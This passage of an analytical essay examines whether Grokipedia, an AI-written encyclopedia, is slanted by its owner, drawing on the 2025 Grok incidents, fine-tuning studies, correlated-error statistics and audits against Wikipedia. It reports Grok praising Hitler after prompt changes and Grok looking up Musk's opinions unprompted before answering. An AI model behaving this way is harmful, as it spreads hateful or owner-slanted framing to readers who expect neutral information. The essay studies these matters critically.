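Musk presented this as a plan for accuracy, as he later did with the rewriting of Wikipedia, but somebody has to decide what counts as missing and what counts as an error. His other remarks indicate what he had in mind. He delayed Grokipedia's launch in October 2025 to "purge out the propaganda", and at the launch he said it would strip the "woke" out of Wikipedia. In both cases he openly stated that he intended to change how an encyclopedia presents its subjects. His remarks don't establish how far the company succeeded, or whether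 he would accept that the result was a slant.

Nick Frosst, a cofounder of the AI company Cohere, told reporters that retraining a model from scratch to remove everything Musk disliked would take a lot of time and money. He expected it to make the model worse, "because it would be removing a lot of data and adding in a bias". The same Egypt Independent report describes using prompts and adjusting the existing model as faster, which fits the events of the following month.

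A model that learns from its own rewrites may not keep its initial slant, either. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained models on tweets by American senators, had them generate new tweets, trained the next models on those, and so on. The output's political lean drifted towards neutral over the generations, and drifted furthest when the original tweets were most partisan. Tweets are short, and nobody selected the output for its politics, as an operator could. Without such selection, though, a slant might fade with each round of retraining.

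### Where control slips

On 8 July 2025, a few days after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. Musk had asked for a less "woke" chatbot, but xAI presumably did not intend the change to go this far.

xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running Grok with different parts of the instructions removed. They published what they found, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The other two were about style, and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. In combination, xAI said, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases. So the engineers of the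 model had written harmless-looking guidance on tone and failed to foresee what it would do next to a political instruction. An encyclopedia has no angry posts to imitate, but it does have sources with a tone of their own.

Fine-tuning can also shift a model further than intended. In the study by Graham and colleagues, one right-leaning model trained on 200 sober answers about economics claimed that most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans was genetic. A left-leaning model, asked to make the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Many of the questions that produced such answers were leading. An operator who wanted a mild, deniable lean would still have to check millions of articles for unexpected claims like these.

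In other cases the model moves opposite to the way the operator intended. Musk wanted an across-the-board correction, but about a third of Grok's answers in the Times test had shifted left by 11 July, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, while more than half had shifted right. The answers also swung left just after one of the July fixes and back again within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

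Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, ran into the same problem in a simpler setting. He trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The political views of both changed substantially, but they ended up similar to each other and without a clear lean. The slant of a finished encyclopedia can also be unexpected. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found that Grokipedia's biographies place liberal politicians further left and conservative ones further right than Wikipedia's do. An order to favour one party would not be expected to produce that pattern.

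Grok's fact-checks have also gone against its owner's side. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams on research into Grok's fact-checks on X. When Grok had access to search, its verdicts roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers, and it labelled posts by Republicans as misinformation more often than posts by Democrats. A model that can look things up will find the same evidence as everyone else unless the operator also restricts the search. Search access protects facts better than framing, because both Orrell entries agree with the evidence.

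A model may sometimes follow its owner's views without being told to. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed, and Newsday also reported, that it searched online for Musk's opinion before answering controversial questions. When asked about the conflict in the Middle East, it explained that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Nobody found an instruction to do this in the system prompt. Willison's guess, as summarised in Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, is that Grok inferred it from knowing who owns the company. If so, Musk may never have requested this lean towards his views, though from the outside it would look just like deliberate steering.

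People noticed most of these changes quickly. By 8 July, users were complaining of a rightward tilt, after Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In November 2025, users noticed it ranking Musk as "the world's top human". But the incidents on record are the ones that people noticed, so they are weak evidence that steering is hard to hide. They also happened in public replies on X, where thousands of users were asking Grok the same questions and comparing the answers. An entry on a mid-sized city's former mayor gets far less attention, so a change from "streamlined" to "shut" would not make the news.

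### What it would cost

Grokipedia has about six million articles. If they average 7,000 words, the whole encyclopedia is 42 billion words long, or roughly 56 billion tokens. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, has a list price of $6 per million output tokens, so writing every article once would cost about $336,000.

That figure covers only the words that readers see. The model also has to read its sources, and if it reads 50,000 tokens for each article, at $2 per million, that adds $600,000. It may also write notes, reasoning and discarded drafts. If these run to twice the length of the finished article, they add another $672,000, for a total of about $1.6 million, or 27 cents an article. Both assumptions are guesses, and heavier research could multiply the bill several times, but the operator owns the model and presumably pays less than the list price.

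The estimate still leaves out search fees, hosting, engineers' salaries and the far larger cost of developing Grok. It also excludes paying people to check whether the articles have the intended slant. The July incident suggests that skipping this check would be unwise. Ten minutes of checking per article, at $20 an hour, would cost $20 million, more than twelve times as much as the writing.

An operator could slant a reference work without rewriting every article. Ruwiki's editors changed less than 2 percent of the pages they had copied, but those pages covered many of the most contested subjects. Rewriting 2 percent of Grokipedia at 27 cents an article would cost about $32,000.

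## Why is one model different from many independent editors?

A single operator can slant thousands of articles with little effort. Human editors have political leanings too, but Wikipedia has hundreds of thousands of editors, and if their leanings are unrelated, they mostly cancel out across the encyclopedia. A leaning that all the articles share does not cancel out, however many articles there are.

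### Why independent leanings cancel

Suppose Port Ansel's encyclopedia covers 1,000 mayors from one party, and each entry either flatters its subject or disparages it. If 1,000 people independently write one entry each, and each is equally likely to lean either way, the two totals will typically differ by only about 32. If one author writes every entry with the same leaning, they will differ by 1,000.

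Most real cases fall between these extremes, and a standard statistical formula covers them. Let an entry's framing error be a number that measures how far it departs from fair treatment, positive if it favours the mayor's party and negative if it is hostile. Variance measures how widely these errors scatter around their expected value, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. Suppose each of N entries has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. At r = 0, knowing one error doesn't help predict another, and at r = 1 they always move together.

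The variance of the average error comes from adding up the contributions of all the entries and dividing by N². Each entry contributes s², and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different entries contributes r times s²:

variance of the average = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = s² [r + (1 − r)/N]

The term (1 − r)/N shrinks as the encyclopedia grows. The other term, r, does not depend on N, so extra articles never reduce it. With s = 1, the results are:

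| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the average, 1,000 articles | The same, 1,000,000 articles | Independent articles that would average out as well as the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.22 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | about 2 |

If the errors in different entries have a correlation of only 0.05, any two entries would look almost unrelated, but the average is typically seven times as far off as it would be with independent errors.

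We can think of the correlation as coming from an error shared by every article, plus a separate random error in each. Latent bias works this way, with the shared error coming from the model's training. If an operator deliberately shifts every article by an amount m, the average also shifts by m, whatever N and r are. The formula describes only the scatter around the expected value, and the operator has moved the expected value itself. With m = 0.5 and otherwise independent errors, the average of 1,000 articles would be 0.5, give or take 0.03, and adding articles would only bring it closer to 0.5.

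A model can be fairer than most editors and still produce a more lopsided encyclopedia. Suppose its errors are half the size of the editors', but the correlation between errors in different articles is 0.5 for the model and 0.05 for the editors. The average of 1,000 articles would then typically be off by 0.35 of an editor's typical error if the model wrote them, and by 0.23 if the editors did. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a similar trade-off in 2021 for institutions that all use one scoring rule, such as employers screening applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the shared rule can look best to each institution while its correlated failures leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

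Averages describe the whole encyclopedia, though, and most readers look up one article at a time. If someone reads only Dana Orrell's entry, a flattering entry on another mayor does nothing to offset the error in that entry. In the example above, this reader would be better off with the model, whose typical error is half as large. Editors' leanings can cancel for this reader only if several people with different views work on the same article.

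### What crowds do to political articles

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) tested how well this works by comparing Wikipedia with *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which relies on selected experts. Greenstein and Zhu matched 3,918 pairs of articles on the same topics in US politics, downloaded on 8 June 2012. Like the researchers who studied Sinclair's stations, they scored slant by partisan phrases, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. A negative score means a Democratic slant. An article's bias is the size of its score, regardless of direction.

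Wikipedia's average slant was −0.06 and Britannica's was −0.02. The average bias of Wikipedia's articles was 0.14, twice Britannica's 0.07. Much of that gap arose because Wikipedia's articles were more than twice as long and so had more room for partisan phrases. Per word, they were slightly less biased than Britannica's.

These figures allow a rough check on whether Wikipedia articles lean independently of one another. The slant of individual articles had a standard deviation of 0.21. If their leanings were independent and centred on zero, the average of 3,918 articles would typically fall within about 0.003 of zero. The actual average was about 0.06 from zero, eighteen times as far, so the articles seem to share a lean, as do Britannica's. A shared lean of that size would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.08 between articles. This estimate is rough because zero on a phrase count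 may not be neutral and some of the scatter comes from the topics themselves.

Articles with more revisions were less biased, but the effect was small. Doubling the revisions was associated with a drop in bias of about 0.01, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. The average article had 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors. If the relation held that far, closing the gap with Britannica through revision alone would take seven more doublings, or 128 times as many revisions. Greenstein and Zhu compared different articles at one date, so heavily revised articles may also have been less biased for other reasons.

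Their earlier work suggests that much of the cancelling of opposing slants on Wikipedia happens between articles rather than within them. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) describes their study of about 70,000 articles on US politics. Articles from Wikipedia's first years had a distinct Democratic slant, and later ones had less. The collection became more neutral mainly because newer articles, some with the opposite slant, came to outnumber the old ones, and only slightly because articles were revised. This makes the encyclopedia more neutral on average but does little for someone reading one of the old articles.

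The mix of editors may matter as well as their number. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 233,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics, on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), from how much text the editor had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. They also invited 500 editors to take a survey, and 118 responded. The inferred scores correlated at 0.35 with the party respondents said they identified with, but that comparison included only 28 people.

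The more editors an article had, the closer their average political score was to zero. Articles whose editors varied more in their politics also got higher grades from a quality model built by Wikimedia Foundation researchers. For political articles, each one-unit increase in the variance of the editors' scores multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6. For social issues and science, the multiplier was about 2. But one unit is a very large increase, since the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the two figures are on the same scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12 percent.

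The discussion pages suggest why mixed teams might do better. The most divided third of teams covered a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least divided third but used a vocabulary 23 percent more varied, perhaps because they were arguing over how to describe the same few things. Divided teams also argued more, but less abusively, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Kharazian and colleagues likewise report that political division among editors was one of Serbian Wikipedia's strengths.

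None of this proves that mixing editors improves articles. Editors choose what to work on, and those willing to work with opponents may be better editors. The quality grade also doesn't measure neutrality. The survey also found articles maintained by like-minded groups, where lone editors who tried to correct the slant had more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans.

### How alike are language models' outputs?

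An operator might try to imitate many independent editors by having the model write each article several times, or by using several models. This would help only if the versions really differed.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

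High scores like these are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which will always be low. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs scored above 0.8, so a high score often reflects little more than a shared topic and style. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and style don't explain all of the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the question was still open, partly because nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

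Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 publicly downloadable models 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered.

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching to another model closed about half of the gap in variety between one model and a group of people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and several people. The comparison had only about three human answers per request and included no version of Grok. The requests were ordinary chatbot questions, and an encyclopedia's house style would probably make human writers more alike too.

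Similar wording would matter less if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The rate was higher for pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

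Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and independent people would be drawn to them too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on the baseline, for example on how far it accounts for question difficulty. A stricter baseline could explain some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

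Shared errors, whatever their source, would cause trouble for an operator that has one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. A second model checking for neutrality could likewise miss a slant that it shares with the first.

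In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes the researcher already knew. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. According to the formula, averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

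The contrast is probably smaller than this. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "30 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without thinking about any of the questions. The human figures also come from separate research.

None of these studies measured how strongly one model's framing errors correlate across articles, which is the correlation that matters most for an encyclopedia. They suggest that running a model again is a poor substitute for asking another editor, and that several models are less diverse than you would expect from their number. Even if models' errors were independent, an operator could still slant the articles deliberately by giving every model the same instruction.

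### Wikipedia's editors are not independent either

A small share of Wikipedia's editors write most of the text. Greenstein and Zhu cite a study of its article on the 2007 Virginia Tech massacre, in which the top tenth of contributors wrote more than 60 percent of the content and 69 percent of contributors made only one or two edits. This concentration makes editors' individual leanings cancel out less well, but even a weak correlation between those leanings has a much larger effect. If the top tenth of 839 contributors wrote 60 percent of an article, with equal shares within that tenth and among the rest, their independent leanings would cancel out about as well as those of 220 equal contributors. If the leanings instead had a correlation of 0.05, even 839 equal contributors would be equivalent to only about 20 independent ones.

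Wikipedia editors' leanings could be correlated for several reasons. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, notes that 80 to 90 percent of the English edition's editors identify as male, and that people who volunteer for the same project tend to share values and often politics. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports that a plurality of them edit from the United States. It also examined the subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, and found that about 72 percent of the political topics tied to particular countries concerned English-speaking ones. Editors must also rely on published sources, so they inherit whatever leanings the press and universities have.

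Rules about sources affect many articles at once. English Wikipedia keeps a "perennial sources" list, which summarises editors' conclusions about publications whose reliability they often debate. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia cofounder and now one of its best-known critics, considers the list an ideologically one-sided blacklist, and says in *Abolish source blacklists* that editors treat it as strict though unofficial policy.

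Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, reply in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that the list is not an inflexible ruling and that editors judge sources in context. They also report that once editors have found a source unreliable, the median time it stays in an article falls to a third of what it was. That is useful if the judgement is right, but it shows one decision can change citations across the encyclopedia. The list is probably the closest thing Wikipedia has to a system prompt, though editors reach these decisions in public and can reopen them.

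Research on Wikipedia's content does find a political lean. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) used language models to classify the sentiment of English Wikipedia passages that mentioned any of 1,628 politically charged terms, such as the names of US presidents, members of Congress and Western prime ministers. Passages mentioning right-of-centre public figures were somewhat more negative than those mentioning left-of-centre ones. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the tendency as mild to moderate. The Manhattan Institute (2024) also reported that terms associated with the left were more often linked with joy, and that some of the same associations appeared in OpenAI's models.

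This is good evidence of a difference in tone, but not of unfairness. A politician who goes to prison for fraud will have a negative article in any honest encyclopedia. Johnson and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's policy is to summarize reliable sources impartially, and those sources may be quite negative themselves. The language models that classified the passages could also have been biased.

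Sanger thinks the problem goes deeper than tone. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, a set of reforms he published in September 2025, accuses Wikipedia of favouring a "globalist", academic, secular and progressive outlook and marginalising other common views. Sanger also argues that what editors call consensus is a sham that silences dissent, and he wants an elected assembly to set editorial policy. He also proposes allowing competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared viewpoint. Wikipedia would then no longer aim to cancel out editors' leanings within an article. Readers would have to compare the versions themselves, and they may read only the one they already agree with.

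Sanger has a point about accountability. In *Reveal who Wikipedia's leaders are*, he finds that only 14.5 percent of the 62 users with the most authority give their full real names. But naming them would also make them easier to pressure. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes Republican politicians demanding the names of the volunteers who settle Wikipedia's disputes.

Yasseri agrees that Wikipedia is biased but argues that its edit histories and discussion pages make the bias visible and correctable. Greenstein and Zhu mention a dispute over gun control in which neither camp persuaded the other, but both camps agreed on wording for each point of view. Visible records don't help much if the people in charge ignore objections, as happened for years on Croatian Wikipedia.

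The correlation among Wikipedia's editors is therefore above zero, so this lean will not disappear as the site grows. But many people's choices determine the lean's size and direction, and no single person can reset it. An owner who disliked the result would have to win over thousands of volunteers because, as DiResta puts it, "there is no editorial team to fire".

### What a single author does better

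A single model can apply one standard to every subject. Wikipedia's editors have stricter source rules for medicine than for most other topics, and its language editions interpret neutrality somewhat differently. If two mayors closed libraries, their articles may describe the closures with different verbs just because different people wrote them. An operator can tell a model to use the same verb for both. Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, accepts that language models can be "faster and more consistent than human beings", though he doubts their work will ever surpass the best of their training data.

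An operator can also correct a mistake everywhere at once. If a court overturns a conviction that 400 articles mention, Wikipedia's editors have to find and change each one, and may overlook some. An operator can search the whole site and have the model rewrite all 400 the same day. Corrections are not always this fast, however. DiResta reported several errors in her Grokipedia entry soon after the site launched, and fixing them took about two weeks.

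A shared slant is harmful because it does not average out across articles, but this also makes it easy to estimate from a sample. With s = 1 and otherwise independent errors, an auditor who had a fair standard for comparison could estimate the shift to within about 0.03 from 1,000 articles. The operator could then remove it from the entire encyclopedia by changing the prompt or retraining the model. Wikipedia has no equivalent fix, because its slant comes from many people's habits and editors have to argue it out article by article.

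Removing a slant is harder if its direction depends on the subject. Koch and Posztos describe the difference between Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of US politicians as an offset of 0.067 to the right, plus 0.227 for each unit of a politician's conservatism. An operator who corrected only the offset would still leave the most liberal politicians' biographies further left than Wikipedia's, and the most conservative politicians' further right. A correction can also have unintended effects, as in July 2025, when xAI's new instructions pushed about a third of Grok's answers to the left. The operator would have to want to remove the slant and measure it again after every change.

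## Does Grokipedia lean, and is the lean its owner's doing?

Several research teams have compared Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia is somewhat to the right of Wikipedia on most of their measures, and the gap is widest in entries on conservative politicians. The cause is harder to establish because researchers cannot see Grok's instructions for writing entries and have to infer them from the finished text.

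*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) studied thousands of Wikipedia's most-edited articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) studied only six pairs of articles, on divisive subjects such as abortion and gun control. The table lists both studies with the other audits.

| Audit | Articles compared | Collected | Site version | Measure |
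|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | 883,858, nearly the whole site | October 2025 | 0.1 | Reliability of cited sources |
| *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* | 395 | October–November 2025 | 0.1 | Praise and conflict in introductions |
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | 17,790 | November 2025 | 0.1 | Political lean of cited outlets |
| Eibl and colleagues | 6 | November–December 2025 | 0.1 or 0.2 | Political lean of sentences |
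| *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* | 1,394 politicians | March 2026 | 0.2 | Neutrality ratings by four LLM judges |
| *Epistemic Substitution* | 1,000 | September 2026 | 0.2 | Types of cited source |
| Koch and Posztos | 1,162, then 1,614 politicians | February and November 2026 | 0.2 and 0.3 | Whose side the author seems to take |

The dates matter because the site keeps changing. The politicians' entries in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* averaged about 15,500 words in version 0.1 and 6,500 in version 0.2. But the median change in length was under 1 percent for entries on 69 heavily edited subjects that *Epistemic Substitution* followed from November 2025 to September 2026.

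### What Grokipedia cites

Shortly after the launch, Triedman and Mantzarlis checked Grokipedia's citations against Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Sources rated "generally unreliable" on that list made up 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's. About 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one blacklisted source, nine times Wikipedia's share. Among articles not marked as adapted from Wikipedia, the figure was 11.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the same subjects on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

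A list written by Wikipedia's editors will naturally favour Wikipedia, but Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings. Sites with high scores made up 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Neither list covers most of the sources that either encyclopedia cites.

Grokipedia's use of low-quality sources looks more like poor filtering than a political choice. Wikipedia almost never cited some of the sites that Grokipedia did. These include Breitbart, a right-wing American outlet, with 566 citations in Grokipedia, but also Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, with 2,903, and Ancient Origins, a site that critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience, with 7,665. An operator who wanted to push American readers to the right would have little use for the last two.

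To measure the political lean of the sources, Yasseri and Mohammadi scored each cited outlet from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and averaged the scores within each article, giving more weight to outlets the article cited more often. The articles fell into two groups. In those that stayed close to Wikipedia's text, the average hardly differed from Wikipedia's. In the others, it tended to move right, although the news outlets they cited most were still predominantly left-leaning.

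The final version of this research appeared in a scientific journal in May 2026. According to Euronews (2026), two-thirds of the Grokipedia articles were heavily rewritten, and those on religion, history, literature and art cited more right-leaning outlets than Wikipedia did. Overall, the two encyclopedias leaned similarly. A January draft had also listed politics among the subjects that shifted right.

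### More citations than Wikipedia, or fewer?

The audits seem to conflict on how much Grokipedia cites. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted almost twice as many citations on Grokipedia as in the matching Wikipedia articles. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, in *Epistemic Substitution*, found fewer on Grokipedia, an average of 257 per article compared with 337 on Wikipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi found 21 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 35 on Wikipedia.

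The choice of articles probably explains most of this. Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied articles from the top of Wikipedia's ranking by number of revisions, where editors have had years to add references. Grokipedia adds roughly 21 citations per 1,000 words in short and long articles alike, so it cites less than Wikipedia on these subjects. Most Wikipedia articles are much shorter and have had far less attention. If Wikipedia covers a village in 300 words with 6 references and Grokipedia covers it in 1,500 words, Grokipedia's article would have about 32 references at its usual rate. Villages and minor athletes far outnumber famous subjects, so Grokipedia can cite more than Wikipedia across the whole site.

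How the studies counted sources may also matter. Mehdizadeh and colleagues split up footnotes that cite several works and traced short references such as "Kotkin 2014" to the books they stand for. Triedman and Mantzarlis worked with web domains, so they may have missed books that Wikipedia cites without a link.

This could also explain a disagreement about academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only 2 among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each citation separately and found that scholarly work made up 10 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 27 percent of Wikipedia's. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count by domain would not include those as academic sources.

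Changes to the site are a less likely explanation. In the 69 articles that Mehdizadeh and colleagues followed over ten months, the median number of citations per 1,000 words went from 22.3 to 21.9.

The kind of sources cited matters more for slant than the number of sources. User-generated content, such as social media posts, made up about five times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and publications by think tanks and other non-profits made up nearly three times as large a share. But neither figure shows the direction of any slant, because the categories group conservative think tanks with progressive ones.

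### How the entries portray politicians

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* looked at introductions, which are often the only part of an article that people read. It excluded very short ones, which left 374 pairs of introductions. A language model labelled each sentence by whether it praised its subject and whether it dwelt on conflict or controversy. The two encyclopedias' scores were moderately correlated, less so for US politics than for geopolitics.

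The biggest differences in US politics favoured the right. Grokipedia's introductions on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's. In general, though, the paper found Grokipedia's language more combative. The researchers picked these pages because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence about how Grokipedia treats Republicans in general.

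*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, a larger audit, gives better evidence on this. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie collected articles on 1,394 people who had served in the governments of 145 countries between 2016 and 2023. They used experts' ratings of each politician's party on nine subjects, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. Four LLMs then rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour, with neutral in the middle.

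On average, the judges rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles as biased. All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles as neutral more often than Grokipedia's.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

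Where the judges saw bias, it was more often in the politician's favour, especially on Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues estimated how the ratings changed with each of nine party positions while the others stayed fixed. For each standard deviation further right on economics, the rating of a Grokipedia article rose by 0.22 points, while Wikipedia's stayed the same. For each standard deviation towards supporting LGBT equality, Grokipedia's rating fell by about 0.10 and Wikipedia's rose by about 0.08. Both encyclopedias therefore leaned, and the strongest effect found was Grokipedia's tilt towards the economic right.

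Grok's verdict on its own encyclopedia is striking, but the gap it found between the two sites was the smallest of the four. The verdict may mean only that Grok applies a different standard when it checks an article against a definition of neutrality it was given than when it writes an article. The difference could come from the writing instructions or from the sources Grok used.

### From one sentence to a pattern

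In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law that prohibits abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia's biography of him reports this plainly. Grokipedia's version gives much the same information but begins with the phrase "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

Koch and Posztos scored both sentences with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. For each sentence, it separately estimated the probabilities that the author supports conservatives and that the author supports liberals. The estimated probability of support for conservatives was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

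A few extra words hardly justify a jump from near zero to near certainty, so a single score like this is not worth much. Koch and Posztos therefore scored every sentence of at least five words in each biography and calculated:

lean = average probability of a conservative author − average probability of a liberal author

lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

DeWine's biography had a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, which is 0.126 further to the right. If most sentences score close to 0 or 1, that means roughly one more sentence in eight reads as though a conservative wrote it.

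DeWine's shift was typical for a Republican. In February 2026, the average for 572 Republicans was also 0.126, and 89 percent of their biographies moved right. For 590 Democrats, the average was 0.001, and 53 percent moved right. Koch and Posztos scored 98,013 biographies of well-known people of all kinds, and the average shift was only 0.002. So Grok's general writing style does not push the score to the right.

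In Democrats' biographies, conservative-sounding and liberal-sounding sentences both became more common by about the same amount, so the two increases cancelled out in the average. In Republicans' biographies, only conservative-sounding sentences became more common.

These figures could mean that Grokipedia favours Republicans as a party, or that it exaggerates whatever politics a person already has. Koch and Posztos used voting records to separate these explanations. Of the politicians in the November sample, 1,022 had a standard score based on their votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). For each one-point increase in this score, a biography's lean rose by 0.210 on Wikipedia and by 0.437, about twice as much, on Grokipedia.

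The gap between the biographies of a Democrat at −0.4 and a Republican at 0.5 would be about 0.19 on Wikipedia and 0.39 on Grokipedia. According to the fitted line, the biography of a politician at −0.3 would have the same lean on both sites. On Grokipedia, the biography of a politician at −0.6 would be 0.07 further left, and that of one at 0.5 would be 0.18 further right. The average for Democrats barely changes because some are to the left of −0.3 and others are to the right, so their shifts largely cancel out.

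Lean also rose about twice as steeply within each party, which a flat bonus for Republicans would not produce. The pattern held for biographies whose lengths were similar on the two sites, so the extra length of Grokipedia's articles does not explain it. The March 2026 rewrite made little difference. In November, the average shifts for the same politicians were 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats.

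Koch and Posztos also ran a check without a language model. They counted phrases typical of Republicans in Congress and found that Grokipedia used them more than Wikipedia did in biographies of Republicans, but not in biographies of Democrats.

### What the measures can miss

An article's framing can differ from the lean of its sources. The favourable and hostile entries on Dana Orrell could both cite the *Courier* and the city auditor, and Yasseri and Mohammadi's method would give them identical scores. If an article cited a conservative outlet to rebut it, the method would still count that as a move to the right. The method also relies on ratings of whole outlets, which reflect American ideas of left and right.

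Classifiers score the text itself, but they can score a description of a view as if it were an endorsement. Eibl and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had trained on newspaper articles, and scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most of the articles on both sites leaned left on average, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six subjects. Grokipedia's averages on gun control and cannabis were around 0.6.

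Some of the labels were odd, though. The classifier marked a Wikipedia sentence as right-leaning, apparently because it reported a philosopher's argument that gun control may be morally wrong. It marked as left-leaning a Grokipedia sentence that gave the number of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School and mentioned renewed calls for federal action. Neither sentence takes a side. With only six pairs of articles, a modest number of such errors could change the averages.

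The same problem affects Koch and Posztos's results, as they acknowledge. Wikipedia's slope of 0.210 is probably due largely to its biographies describing what politicians stand for. If Grokipedia's biographies devoted twice the share of their sentences to policy positions that Wikipedia's do, its slope could be twice as large without Grok favoring any side. Comparing articles of similar length doesn't rule this out, because one article can still have a larger share about policy than the other.

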